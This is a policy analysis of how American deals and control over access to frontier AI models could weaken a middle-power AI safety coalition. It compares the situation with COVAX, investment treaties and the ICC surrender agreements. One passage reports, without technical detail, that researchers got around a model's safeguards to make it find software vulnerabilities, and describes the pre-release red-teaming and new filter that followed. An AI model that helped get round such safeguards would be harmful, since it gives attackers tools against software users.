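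Most of the likely members of a middle-power safety coalition have stayed out of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Ludovika, a Hungarian university's commentary site, attributes the EU's absence to its binding AI law, which is unlikely to be compatible with the organisation's approach. Serbia did join, and CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* treats that as a warning to Europe, though it judges China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far. Brazil and Indonesia, which also joined, are larger losses for a broad coalition. Their membership would not prevent them from joining one, but the letter from Washington would be an obstacle if it were ever sent.

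### A duty to consult first

American trade agreements contain a less drastic condition. The United States and Malaysia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade on 26 October 2025, in which Malaysia accepted digital terms in exchange for limits on American tariffs. Malaysia must consult the United States before it enters a new digital trade agreement with another country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". If Malaysia signs a wider trade agreement that jeopardizes those interests, and consultations fail, the United States may end its agreement with Malaysia and restore its tariffs.

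A duty to consult leaves the final decision with Malaysia, but American officials would learn of a planned agreement early enough to offer one participant better terms or threaten another. A coalition is easiest to stop while it is still being planned, because no member has yet invested in it.

The clause would not obviously cover a safety coalition. Ministers who agree to share incident reports have not made a digital trade agreement. A pact under which members accept one another's safety tests, and admit only the models that pass, is closer to being one, since it would determine which digital products could enter their markets. The agreement does not define "essential" interests, so the meaning of the term could be disputed.

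Two other terms could affect the content of safety rules. Malaysia may not discriminate against American digital services, and it may not require American companies to hand over source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business. A test would probably comply with both terms if it applied equally to American, Chinese and European models and examined only how a finished model behaves, but a demand for the training code might violate the second. A coalition that wants to include countries with such agreements would therefore have a practical reason to design its tests around behaviour.

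It is unclear how much these terms now bind Malaysia. The agreement was to take effect only after both governments had completed their domestic procedures. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law used to impose the original tariffs did not authorise them. The ruling removed much of what Malaysia had bargained to avoid, although Washington has continued to threaten tariffs, as it did in August over Britain's digital tax. The clauses are therefore better evidence of what American negotiators ask for than of how Malaysia will behave.

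Among the other countries that accepted terms against digital regulation, Argentina has also since joined Pax Silica, while Indonesia became a founding member of WAICO. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that American plans to extend a Pax Silica customs project beyond Panama include Indonesia. The United States published the call for that project on 1 July, two weeks before Indonesia signed the Chinese agreement, so the plan does not prove that the United States tolerates double membership. If American officials now dropped Indonesia from the project, that would be an early sign that they were applying the exclusivity condition.

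### How the EU joined Pax Silica

The EU's accession to Pax Silica shows how a few members can change a whole group's choices. Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026) reports that Greece, Finland and Sweden had moved to join on their own by the start of June 2026. (Tanner and colleagues list Greece among the partners that joined at the summit later that month, so it may have decided to join before it formally signed.) The European Commission wanted the EU to join as a bloc, and the three countries' moves increased the pressure to do so.

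France objected most strongly. It described Pax Silica as an attempt to colonise Europe and said it contradicted a plan the Commission was about to publish for making the EU less dependent on foreign technology. France and several other governments asked who would run Pax Silica, how it related to the G7, and whether it could limit the EU's freedom to decide on export controls and foreign investment. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands favoured joining, arguing that Europe should present a united front to Washington.

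After consulting the State Department, the Commission assured governments that the declaration was a political statement with no legal force and would not interfere with the EU's internal decisions. France disputed reports that it alone had held up the Commission's mandate, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. On 25 June the Commission signed for the whole EU. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the Commission said that working with partners would contribute to European "tech sovereignty", nearly the opposite of the French view.

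The sequence resembles the contracting models in one respect. Once three countries had joined, the EU could no longer stay out as a bloc. Some members would have direct access to Washington while the Commission had none, and France could not restore the earlier position even if it disliked the arrangement. However, Europe's dependence on foreign chips was an independent reason to join, and Germany and the Netherlands might well have pressed for accession even if no country had gone first.

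Even though the European governments joined as a bloc, some still signed separately, with Germany and the Netherlands doing so at the same summit and Italy in July. Bean describes Pax Silica as a hub with spokes, combining a common declaration with individual agreements between the United States and each partner. This lets Washington ask different things of different European governments. The united front was therefore quite weak, since the countries that had argued for it could still be approached one at a time.

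### Did joining weaken EU AI policy?

Four days after the Commission signed, the EU adopted a law that postponed important parts of its AI Act. The history of the amendments suggests that the postponement had another cause, although the timing looks suspicious.

The AI Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as decisions about jobs or credit. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments, summarised in the Council of the EU's announcement, delay them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Machinery is exempt from direct application of the Act, though the Commission can set safety requirements for it under other law. National authorities also have another year to set up supervised environments where companies can test new systems.

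The Commission proposed these changes in November 2025, a month before the United States launched Pax Silica. Parliament and the Council agreed on them in early May 2026, seven weeks before the EU joined. EU leaders had already called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, after reports by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi on Europe's economic weakness. AI was one item in a series of ten packages that also covered farming, chemicals and defence.

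European companies pushed hard for the delay. In July 2025 more than 40 of them, including Airbus, the chip-machine maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked in an open letter for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. They complained that the rules were complicated and that the compliance standards were not ready. The machinery exemption also looks more like a concession to Europe's manufacturers than to OpenAI.

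American pressure may also have contributed in other ways. Washington had been criticising European technology rules well before it launched Pax Silica, and the EU's trade agreement with the United States provides for buying at least $40 billion of American AI chips. Officials who already wanted to delay the rules could have used a trade dispute as another argument. But Pax Silica came too late to have caused the proposal. By the test for defection, the EU would almost certainly have postponed these rules without joining.

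The amendments also affected frontier safety less than the headlines suggested. They do not postpone the Act's separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which a safety coalition would build on. The new law also makes some rules stricter. It bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material, and it shortens the grace period for labeling AI-generated content from six months to three.

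In the same spring, on 15 May 2026, the EU ratified the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in Verdragenbank, a Dutch treaty register. Canada and Japan had signed the convention in February 2025, but the register shows no ratification by either. The timing of the EU's ratification makes it unlikely that the bloc was giving up binding rules to please Washington.

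Pax Silica could still have an effect later. But if the Commission hesitates to enforce the Act against an American developer, that alone won't show that Pax Silica was the reason, because the Commission could also lose chips and tariff relief in a dispute. A particular decision would be better evidence, such as an investigation that officials dropped after an American complaint, together with their reasons for dropping it.

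### Whether non-binding texts change anything

Bean reports that critics have called Pax Silica non-binding and unfocused. Some months after the June summit, Pax Silica had produced few results and had not completed any major partnership with private companies. On this view, the documents are mostly ceremonial, and governments sign them because signing requires little of them, then do what they would have done anyway. Kazakhstan's conduct supports this view, and so does the EU's so far.

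But when an agreement requires almost nothing, a government that refuses to sign seems to be making a point, and it may have to explain itself to Washington and to its own companies. France raised reasonable questions about export controls and investment, yet public discussion largely treated it as the obstacle. A smaller country with the same doubts would probably have kept quiet. Canada is isolated in a different way, because it has been left out of Pax Silica, where its closest partners now discuss AI supply chains with the United States.

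The stronger evidence that non-binding texts matter is how quickly American officials were ready to treat one as a commitment. In June the Commission told European governments that the declaration was a political statement. By August the State Department had a draft that called the unchanged declaration a commitment and derived a membership condition from it. A government that signs a vague text therefore takes some risk over how the other side will later read it, and the risk is larger when the other side issues the export licences.

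That suggests the wording matters less than how much a country depends on the United States. Uzbekistan can disregard an American draft because it can get much of what it needs from China. Japan would find that harder, and its officials might avoid a confrontation even if no one cited the statement to them. There is no public sign yet that a government has dropped a safety rule because of these texts.

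Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 could be the first real test of whether the June 2026 statement changes policy. The planned Manchester Compact would ask governments to support independent checks on AI developers, and many of the statement's signatories will have to decide whether such checks belong in a "pro-growth" environment. Bargaining over that phrase would be visible in the drafts. If a government that supported independent checks before signing then cited the statement as a reason to weaken them, that would be the clearest case so far of a soft promise changing policy.

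## Dependence on access to frontier models

A government that signs a deal for AI models can usually give them up without much trouble at first, but it becomes dependent on them as officials build services around them. The supplier and its home government then gain influence over its policy, even if the contract never mentions regulation. In June 2026 the United States cut off access to two of the newest models within hours, although no public evidence links that decision to any other country's safety rules.

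### How dependence grows after signing

A switching cost is what a customer spends or loses by moving to another supplier. A tax office that uses a model only to sort letters can replace it in weeks. If the office has connected the model to its case files, trained its staff to use it and had lawyers approve its use in decisions, it must do all of that again for a new model. It will probably also run both models side by side for some months to compare their mistakes.

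Suppose a government would lose 5 units of value if it lost its supplier in the first year of a deal, and 60 units in the fifth. It values a common safety test at 10 units, but the supplier dislikes the test. The government sees a one-in-four chance of losing the supplier if it supports the test. The expected loss is 1.25 units in the first year and 15 in the fifth, so the government supports the test in the first year and opposes it in the fifth, although the contract is the same and the supplier may have made no threats.

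A government can reduce its dependence by keeping a second supplier ready, though a second American supplier gives no protection against the US government. Even a national model may rely on American technology. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, according to Brookings. France wants to give a "sovereign" AI assistant to about one million civil servants, Maddyness reports. But in a written question in the Assemblée nationale, a deputy complained that the government had not disclosed where the assistant would run, and noted that three American firms hold about 70 per cent of the European cloud market.

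Cyber defence creates a stronger need for the newest models. An office that processes permits can manage with last year's model, but a defender needs one that finds weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first organisations to use its Mythos Preview model had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. But it wrote that checking and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. A defender with a long list of known flaws would lose little from a short interruption in access, but much more from one that lasted until attackers had comparable models.

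Forethought argues the opposite, that heavier use protects middle powers because it makes cutting them off more expensive for the companies. This gives a company good reason to keep supplying them, but it is less reassuring about the US government, which does not bear the lost sales directly.

### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to vetted organisations because the model could help attackers as well as defenders. On 2 June 2026 it extended access to about 150 more organisations, mostly operators of critical infrastructure and suppliers of widely used software. Winter-Levy's Carnegie Endowment article, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), counts fifteen partner countries. They included Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to press reports cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+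 Countries*. The Canadian government also had access. The Star's *Wary of Americans, Canada bets on its own AI* reported on 8 June 2026 that Carney cited this access as an example of the continuing importance of American companies, even as Canada aligned its AI plans with other middle powers.

The next day Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, with strong safeguards, was for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, was for trusted partners. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

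Some organisations kept access to the older Mythos Preview. Two American firms, Cisco and Dragos, confirmed that they still had it, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, learned that it would not get the access it had been offered, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Anthropic did not explain how it was deciding who kept the preview, so it is unclear how much of this pattern was due to the US order rather than the company's own caution.

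The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could find the same flaws. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but foreign members of the cybersecurity programme still had to wait for Mythos 5.

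The US government retained leverage over Anthropic afterwards. DW reports that the company agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and tell it about malicious activity. The Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the request of the government, which had issued no public order. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said this should not become the long-term default. The government approved customers one by one, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the government cleared a broad launch on 8 July. A foreign ministry trying to replace Fable 5 with OpenAI's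 newest model in late June would have needed permission from the same government.

### Control over access and pressure on safety rules

The episode is strong evidence that the US government can interrupt access to American models regardless of what a company has promised its customers, but it is not evidence that the government uses this power to weaken other countries' safety rules. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a suspected way around the model's safeguards and mentions no foreign law. American customers also lost access to both models, which makes it less likely that the order was meant to punish a foreign regulator.

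The immediate result was a more restrictive Fable 5. A safety coalition might also want to withdraw a model until the developer fixed a weakness, though it would need a better procedure. Anthropic said the directive gave no details of the security concern and officials had supplied only verbal evidence. The company supports letting governments block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and transparent procedures.

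Brookings expects that Washington might respond to a middle-power AI project by attaching conditions to chip licences, tightening cloud contract terms or using security relationships to discourage participation. Chatham House warns that countries aligned with an AI superpower may in future have to adopt its standards and regulations, even where these conflict with their own preferences.

On 3 June, before the cut-off, the European Commission proposed a technology package that would apply a strong European sovereignty requirement to only about 10 per cent of public cloud contracts. According to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), the competition economist Cristina Caffarra said that the Commission had weakened an earlier version under pressure from Washington. Even if she is right, the rules concern where suppliers come from rather than whether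 their models are safe.

A cut-off could also weaken support for safety rules, even if the United States demanded nothing. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, responded to the June order by criticising Britain for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) argued that talk of "existential risk" served to justify locking down the most advanced models. Politicians who come to see safety as an excuse for American control, or as a distraction from catching up, will be harder to recruit for a common test.

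### Access for safety testing

Public safety institutes need access to a model and its safeguards before release. In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, Britain's AI Security Institute, the US government and private testers looked for ways around its safeguards. The company's cooperation therefore gave Britain, a middle power, early knowledge that it could not have gained by buying the finished product. A coalition whose members lack expertise in testing models would benefit if Britain shared what it learned, as it did with its analysis of Mythos in April.

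An American order could end that access. The wording of the June directive, as Anthropic described it, would have covered British officials too. It is not publicly known whether the institute lost access or received an exemption. If it lost access, a coalition relying on Britain could not have tested Fable 5's safeguards while they were in dispute.

The published terms are much more detailed for American testers. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic promised the US government:

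- early access to the models and their safeguards, with company staff working beside the government's evaluators;
- notice of significant misuse and of new ways around the safeguards;
- computing power for government testing and research.

The Commerce Department, which houses the American testing centre CAISI, also has export controls to fall back on if a company stops cooperating.

Britain has no comparable threat, and its memorandum with OpenAI is voluntary. The detailed terms of the AI Security Institute's access, including whether a company can review or delay the institute's findings, do not appear to be public. The testing powers the government proposed in October would make Britain less dependent on companies' goodwill, but the United States could still order an American company not to hand over its model.

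An institute that hopes to receive the next model has a reason to phrase its criticism gently, publish late or avoid a test that the company dislikes. No public evidence shows that any institute has done this. It would be hard to detect because outsiders see only the final report. One sign would be if an institute's findings repeatedly differed from those of researchers who had no special access to lose.

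The testing of Fable 5 shows why the terms of publication matter. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Readers had to rely on Anthropic for this verdict on its own product. Its summary may be accurate, and CAISI, which is part of the department that had just restricted the model, had little reason to flatter the company.

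### Whether a cut-off unites or divides the members

A cut-off might strengthen a coalition by showing its members that no separate deal can guarantee access. In June, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, responded to a cut-off by calling on the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. DW reported that the German and French research institutes DFKI and Inria were about to set up a joint AI centre, with offices opening from July.

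This is modest evidence for unity, and it concerns capacity more than safety. Governments also continued to move closer to Washington. The EU joined Pax Silica at a summit held while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said there that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. Asked about the Anthropic order, the department said that American technological dominance was compatible with protecting critical technologies.

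Whether a cut-off unites members probably depends on how the United States restores access. If every member loses the same model, they all have a reason to negotiate together or build an alternative. But if the US government then readmits them one at a time, each has a reason to stay on good terms with it and let the others wait. This would resemble the divide-and-conquer offers in the contracting models, with a place on the approved list as the reward. The June restrictions began with a ban on all foreign nationals, but the US government soon began approving access selectively. In the letter that restored some access to Mythos 5, quoted by Fortune (2026), the commerce secretary referred to "certain trusted partners".

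France changed course most visibly. On 16 June, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced €655 million of new public investment in AI and said the domestic intelligence agency would stop working with the American data-analysis company Palantir, according to Arab News' *French spies drop AI giant Palantir over US overreliance fears* (2026). The French company ChapsVision will replace Palantir. Lecornu said France should not rely on partners "capable of turning off the access tap", as quoted in Modern Ghana's *French spies break with data-analysis giant Palantir*.

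The cut-off was probably not the only reason for France's decision to move away from Palantir. French intelligence officials had called Palantir a temporary solution ever since the first contract in 2016, yet the agency renewed it in 2019 and 2022, Euronews (2026) reports. Palantir replied to Lecornu that its contract was still "fully in force". The ten-year reliance on a temporary solution is a good example of switching costs, and France still has to complete the switch. The decision does not change France's position on frontier safety, and there is no public sign that any government adopted or dropped a safety rule because of the June episode.

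### When access matters most

Winter-Levy distinguishes four possible futures for middle powers by how fast the best models improve and how far ahead they are of open-source or other cheap alternatives, a gap the article calls the "frontier premium". The two can increase together, since heavy spending on computing power may produce both faster progress and a larger gap.

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap between the leading systems and the rest is large. One company or a small group has systems that others cannot easily copy, and the United States has the means and the motive to restrict them. A member that lost access would fall further behind every month, and its government would be most tempted to give up a coalition commitment in return for a place on the approved list. The coalition's tests would be most useful in this world, because rapid progress would leave less time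 to find and fix dangerous faults, but the coalition would also be hardest to hold together.

The Tiered Access scenario presumably combines a large gap with slower progress. A country outside the top tier would still have worse models, but it would have more time to negotiate or build a substitute. In the remaining scenarios, Transform or Die and Adopt for Advantage, cheap alternatives would stay close to the best models, so losing an American supplier would matter less, especially for a government that kept an open-weight model ready as a fallback. The names suggest that a country that was slow to use AI could still fall behind, even with every model available to it.

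Different scenarios can apply to different uses at the same time. A school that loses Fable 5 can return to an older model, but a power-grid operator that does the same may face attackers with a better one. A coalition could therefore expect a member's cybersecurity agency to resist a confrontation with Washington more strongly than its education ministry would, even if both use the same supplier.

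Winter-Levy recommends that governments look for leverage at chokepoints in the AI supply chain, which would be useful in nearly every scenario, and most useful where AI poses the greatest threat to middle powers. The Netherlands has such leverage through ASML's chipmaking machines. It could demand access to frontier models for the whole coalition, but Washington would concede less by promising access for Dutch institutions alone.

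## How bilateral deals affected three earlier coalitions

In three well-documented cases outside AI, governments shared an aim and then received offers that conflicted with it. Rich members of COVAX, the pooled Covid-19 vaccine scheme, bought directly from manufacturers, and the pool delivered less than half of what it had promised. Developing countries voted together at the United Nations against a strict rule on compensating foreign investors, then individually signed treaties with stricter terms. The International Criminal Court withstood these offers better. About 100 countries agreed not to hand Americans over to it, but many of its members refused, and some lost American aid as a result.

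### COVAX and the queue for vaccines

Three organisations led COVAX: the World Health Organization, the vaccine research fund CEPI, and Gavi, which finances vaccines for poorer countries. About 190 countries took part, with rich countries meant to help the others get vaccines, according to *A new definition for global bioethics*. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity* describes it as a buyers' club and says it hoped to cover at most 20 per cent of its target populations that year. Governments that joined could still buy vaccines elsewhere.

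Several rich countries opened their own talks with vaccine manufacturers early on, and some middle-income countries soon did the same. EU members bought through a joint programme. *Understanding the challenges to COVID-19 vaccines and treatment options, herd immunity* puts rich countries' purchases at 5.9 billion doses. These countries have about 14 per cent of the world's people, so they bought roughly five doses per person. They reserved 83 per cent of the doses from Pfizer and BioNTech and 73 per cent of those from Moderna. Pfizer agreed to sell COVAX only 40 million doses, and COVAX had received little more than 1 million of them by mid-May 2021.

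COVAX missed its targets from the start. It had expected to deliver up to 100 million doses by the end of March 2021 but delivered 38 million, according to *The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines*. African countries received 18.2 million of the 66 million doses they expected in the first half of the year. *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* reports that COVAX had delivered 957 million doses by the end of December, less than a tenth of all doses administered by then. COVAX's contracts reserved a fifth of those 957 million for rich countries, which left about 765 million for everyone else.

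### How much of the shortfall came from separate deals

COVAX fell about 1.04 billion doses short. *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* calls the accumulation of separate deals by rich countries the most significant cause. That is convincing for early 2021, when factories could make only so many doses and each one promised to a rich country was unavailable to COVAX. Besides unequal buying, *Scientific rationale for developing potent RBD-based vaccines targeting COVID-19* lists shortages of raw materials, manufacturing delays, safety concerns and new variants. *Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency in COVAX* adds patents, which manufacturers used to limit supply. More than 100 countries eventually supported a campaign to waive them, but COVAX took no firm position.

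Export restrictions also mattered, above all India's. COVAX was counting on AstraZeneca doses from India's Serum Institute, but the Indian government stopped most vaccine exports in the spring of 2021, during a severe wave of infections at home, and deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November. By 28 April India had exported a total of 66.37 million doses through COVAX, commercial contracts and its own aid programme, according to *Addressing Different Needs*. At that pace, somewhat under 20 million a month, another eight months of exports would have added about 150 million doses. That is a seventh of COVAX's shortfall, and only some of those doses would have gone to COVAX. This estimate probably understates the damage, because Indian production was growing and COVAX had planned on much larger deliveries later in the year.

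It is harder to say how much the shortage of money mattered. COVAX had to raise funds from donors while rich governments could already sign contracts, so it ordered late. With more money in mid-2020 it could have ordered sooner, but it would still have been competing with governments that could pay more. The separate deals therefore made the late funding more harmful, so the blame cannot be simply divided between the two.

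*Towards a new model of global health justice* reports that the world was producing nearly 1.5 billion doses a month by September 2021. At that rate, COVAX's entire shortfall equalled three weeks of production. The article treats bilateral purchases as a primary driver of access at the start of the year, but later gives more weight to other causes, including secrecy about prices, production volumes and delivery dates. Countries with early contracts presumably still had priority in the autumn, but bilateral deals are a weaker explanation for access in those months.

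The early contracts may also have increased the total supply. Manufacturers built capacity before they knew whether their vaccines worked, partly because rich governments had promised to buy. If every government had waited for COVAX to raise money, there might have been fewer doses to share. So the separate deals caused an unknown part of COVAX's shortfall of 1.04 billion doses against its plan.

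The rich members had broken no rule and had stayed in COVAX, and many gave it money and doses. In this respect, COVAX is a clear case of hollowing out. Vaccine doses are a weaker comparison for AI models, because a dose that one country uses is gone, whereas many countries can use the same model at once. Advanced chips and places on a restricted access list are more like vaccine doses.

### Investment treaties and Guzman's argument

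The second case concerns what a government owes a foreign company when it seizes the company's property. In 1938, during a dispute over land in Mexico, US secretary of state Cordell Hull stated the traditional answer, that the government must pay "prompt, adequate, and effective" compensation. Developing countries came to reject this standard, known as the Hull Rule. In 1962 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution requiring only "appropriate" compensation. Resolutions in the 1970s went further, and one from 1973 entitled each state to determine for itself the amount and the method of payment.

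Over the same years, developing countries began to sign bilateral investment treaties with richer ones. West Germany signed the first two in 1959, with the Dominican Republic and Pakistan. A typical treaty gives foreign investors more rights than the Hull Rule did. It protects their contracts, lets them take profits home in hard currency and allows them to bring the host government before an international tribunal without their own government's approval. Until the mid-1980s states rarely signed more than twenty treaties a year, but in the 1990s they averaged over a hundred. By 1998 there were more than 1,300, involving some 160 states, according to Vandevelde (1998).

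In *Why LDCs Sign Treaties That Hurt Them*, the law professor Andrew Guzman (1998) explained the contradiction as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by making a choice that leaves all of them worse off when they all make it. A host government has every reason to promise a company good treatment before the company builds a factory, but investors fear that it will break the promise afterward, when it may gain by doing so. A treaty enforced by a tribunal makes the promise believable, which gives the country an advantage over its rivals until they sign treaties as well.

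In a simple example, two similar countries both want a factory worth 10. A country that signs a treaty gives up some freedom to tax, regulate or expropriate, which it values at 3. If only one country signs, it gets the factory. If both sign or neither does, each has an even chance of getting it.

| This country's choice | Payoff if the rival refuses | Payoff if the rival signs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 5 | 0 |
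| Sign | 7 | 2 |

Signing is worth 2 more to each country whatever the other does, so both sign and end up with 2 instead of 5. The investor gets better protection without paying for it, since it would have built the factory in one of the two countries anyway. In the five-member example of a safety coalition, a company usually had to pay at least a few members to be sure of success. Here competition for the factory is enough to make both countries sign.

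Guzman considered and rejected two other explanations. One was that developing countries had simply changed their minds about compensation. The other was that they attacked the Hull Rule as a bargaining tactic, to make investors' home governments offer something in return for a treaty. This second explanation would resolve the contradiction, because a country can consistently oppose a rule that binds everyone and still grant the same protection in exchange for concessions. The working-paper version, *Explaining The Popularity of Bilateral Investment Treaties* (Guzmán, 1997), argued that the treaties may reduce developing countries' welfare, which is hard to reconcile with a successful bargaining tactic.

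### Did countries sign because their rivals had?

*Competing for Capital* (Elkins, Guzman and Simmons, 2006) tests the argument on treaties signed from 1959 through 1999. It examines every pair of countries in each year, except pairs in which both were rich, and estimates what made a pair without a treaty more likely to sign one. One version of the analysis covers 6,781 pairs and 1,125 treaties.

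The crucial variable was the average number of treaties that a country's rivals had in force the year before, with more similar rivals given more weight. Each additional treaty in this average raised a country's rate of signing by 5 per cent when the researchers measured similarity by export markets, 11 per cent when they used the kinds of goods exported, and 4 per cent when they used workforce and infrastructure. On the exported-goods measure, a country whose rivals averaged fifteen treaties was nearly 20 percentage points more likely to have signed by the late 1990s than one whose rivals had none.

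Countries that export oil and metals signed treaties more slowly than others, which is some evidence that competition drove the process more than pressure from rich governments did. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a country exporting nothing else would have signed at a rate about 27 per cent lower than a country with no such exports. If investors' home governments had driven the process, these exporters should have signed faster, because a mine can't move and its owners therefore have the most to fear from a broken promise and the most reason to want a treaty. Competition would explain the slower signing, since a country with copper has few rivals for investment, while a country that wants a shoe factory competes with almost every other country.

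Host countries also seem to have chosen when to sign. Rich countries kept standard treaties ready for decades, while developing countries tended to sign theirs in bursts. The terms hardly varied, which suggests that hosts could only accept or reject the standard text. Pressure may also have played a part, because countries borrowing from the International Monetary Fund signed at a rate about 40 per cent higher than others.

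The Caribbean Community tried to stop the competition with written guidelines, under which members were to keep the right to nationalise property and to decide the compensation themselves. Jamaica, one of the larger members, already belonged when the community adopted them. Yet between 1987 and 1994 it signed treaties with Britain, Germany, France, the United States and five other countries on terms that conflicted with the guidelines. This is the closest the investment case comes to a coalition with its own rules on side deals.

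Several of the Hull Rule's loudest opponents resisted signing treaties for much longer. Mexico had signed only two by the late 1990s. Brazil signed its first in 1994, and none of its ten had entered into force by the end of the decade. India followed a similar pattern. These countries have large markets, and investors would probably have come even without a treaty.

### Objections to the investment case

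*The BIT Generation's Emergence as a Collective Action Problem* disputes that signing the treaties was a prisoner's dilemma. Countries joined at different times over several decades, and a shared system of investment rules may become more useful as more of them join. A late signer would then benefit from the earlier treaties, whereas in Guzman's argument it is only trying to undo the damage they caused. The two accounts differ on whether the signers harmed one another, but both predict that a country will follow its rivals, so the 2006 test can't fully distinguish between them.

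Vandevelde, writing in the same year as Guzman, doubted that the treaties marked a victory for free-market ideas and saw instead a "momentary convergence of nationalist interests". That fits quite well with the idea that countries were competing for capital, but it is also consistent with many countries wanting treaties in the same decade for separate reasons.

Elkins and colleagues reported some results that did not fit their theory. They had expected countries with a poor reputation for law and order to need treaties most, but countries with better reputations signed faster. They also struggled to explain treaties between very poor countries. At a round of talks that France financed in 2001, about twenty mostly French-speaking countries produced 42 treaties, although little capital was likely to flow from Burkina Faso to Chad.

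It is also uncertain whether the treaties attracted the investment that governments were competing for, and early studies disagreed. Bauerle Danzman (2016) found that treaties were associated with more infrastructure investment only if they gave investors strong rights to arbitration. Those treaties also cost the host country the most if it breaches them. Tribunals have ordered the Czech Republic to pay $350 million and Lebanon $266 million. Elkins and colleagues took no position on whether developing countries gained or lost overall.

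The developing countries' commitment to one another was also weak. They had voted for resolutions asserting each state's right to set compensation, but in doing so they had not promised to refuse a treaty. The case is therefore good evidence that competition can make a common position ineffective in practice, but it can't show what would have happened to a binding one.

### Agreements not to surrender Americans

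The International Criminal Court tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, took effect in July 2002 and obliges members to hand over suspects the court seeks. The United States did not join because it objected that the court might prosecute American soldiers and officials for legitimate operations. In 2002 it began asking other governments to promise not to surrender Americans to the court without US consent.

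The Americans relied on Article 98 of the statute. Georgetown Law Library's *International Criminal Court* (2009) reproduces the clause, which bars the court from requesting a surrender that would make a country break an international agreement requiring the consent of the state that sent the person. Washington argued that new agreements covering all Americans fell under this clause. The EU and many human rights groups thought the American draft went well beyond it.

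Congress backed the request with a law that barred military aid to court members that had not signed an agreement. NATO countries and certain other allies were exempt, and the president could grant waivers. Statewatch's *USA deliberately undermining the International Criminal Court* reports that the administration cut military aid to 35 countries in July 2003. A later law extended the bar to some economic aid.

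In November 2003 John Bolton, the official in charge of the campaign, said that 70 countries had signed deals, including 50 of the 90 countries that OODA Loop (2003) calls the court's "signatories". Far more than 90 countries had signed the statute by then, so Bolton presumably meant those that had ratified it. If so, more than half of the court's members had accepted a deal within about eighteen months. Angola became the hundredth country to sign one in May 2005.

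These totals overstate the damage because they include countries such as India and Israel that had never joined the court and so had no commitment to break. They also include governments that signed without ratifying. By June 2003, 37 governments had signed but only a handful had ratified, according to Scoop's *EU Moves To Prevent U.S. Anti-ICC Pressure* (2003).

It is also unclear whether the agreements would work. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Criminal Court (ICC)* explains that the court has neither accepted nor rejected the American reading of Article 98. If the court requested the surrender of an American, a country that had signed an agreement might still have to choose between its promise to the court and its promise to the United States.

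### Who refused, and what it cost them

Court members in Latin America and the Caribbean divided fairly evenly over the agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Article 98 Agreements and Sanctions on U.S. Foreign Aid to Latin America* (2007) lists 22 court members in the region. Nine had agreements in force. Twelve did not and faced aid cuts, including Brazil, Mexico, Peru and Bolivia. Bolivia had signed an agreement but not ratified it. Argentina had no agreement but was exempt from the cuts as a U.S. ally. Mexico already knew it might lose aid when it ratified the Rome Statute in October 2005.

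Most of them lost fairly little money by refusing. In the year before the cuts, the twelve countries together received $4.65 million in American military training, an average of less than $400,000 each. The loss was more serious for Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru. It also hurt the United States, which had trained 771 officers and officials from these countries that year and trained almost none the next. American policymakers began to worry about losing influence over the region's armed forces. In October 2006 Congress lifted the ban on training, and the following month President Bush waived the cuts in economic aid for 14 countries.

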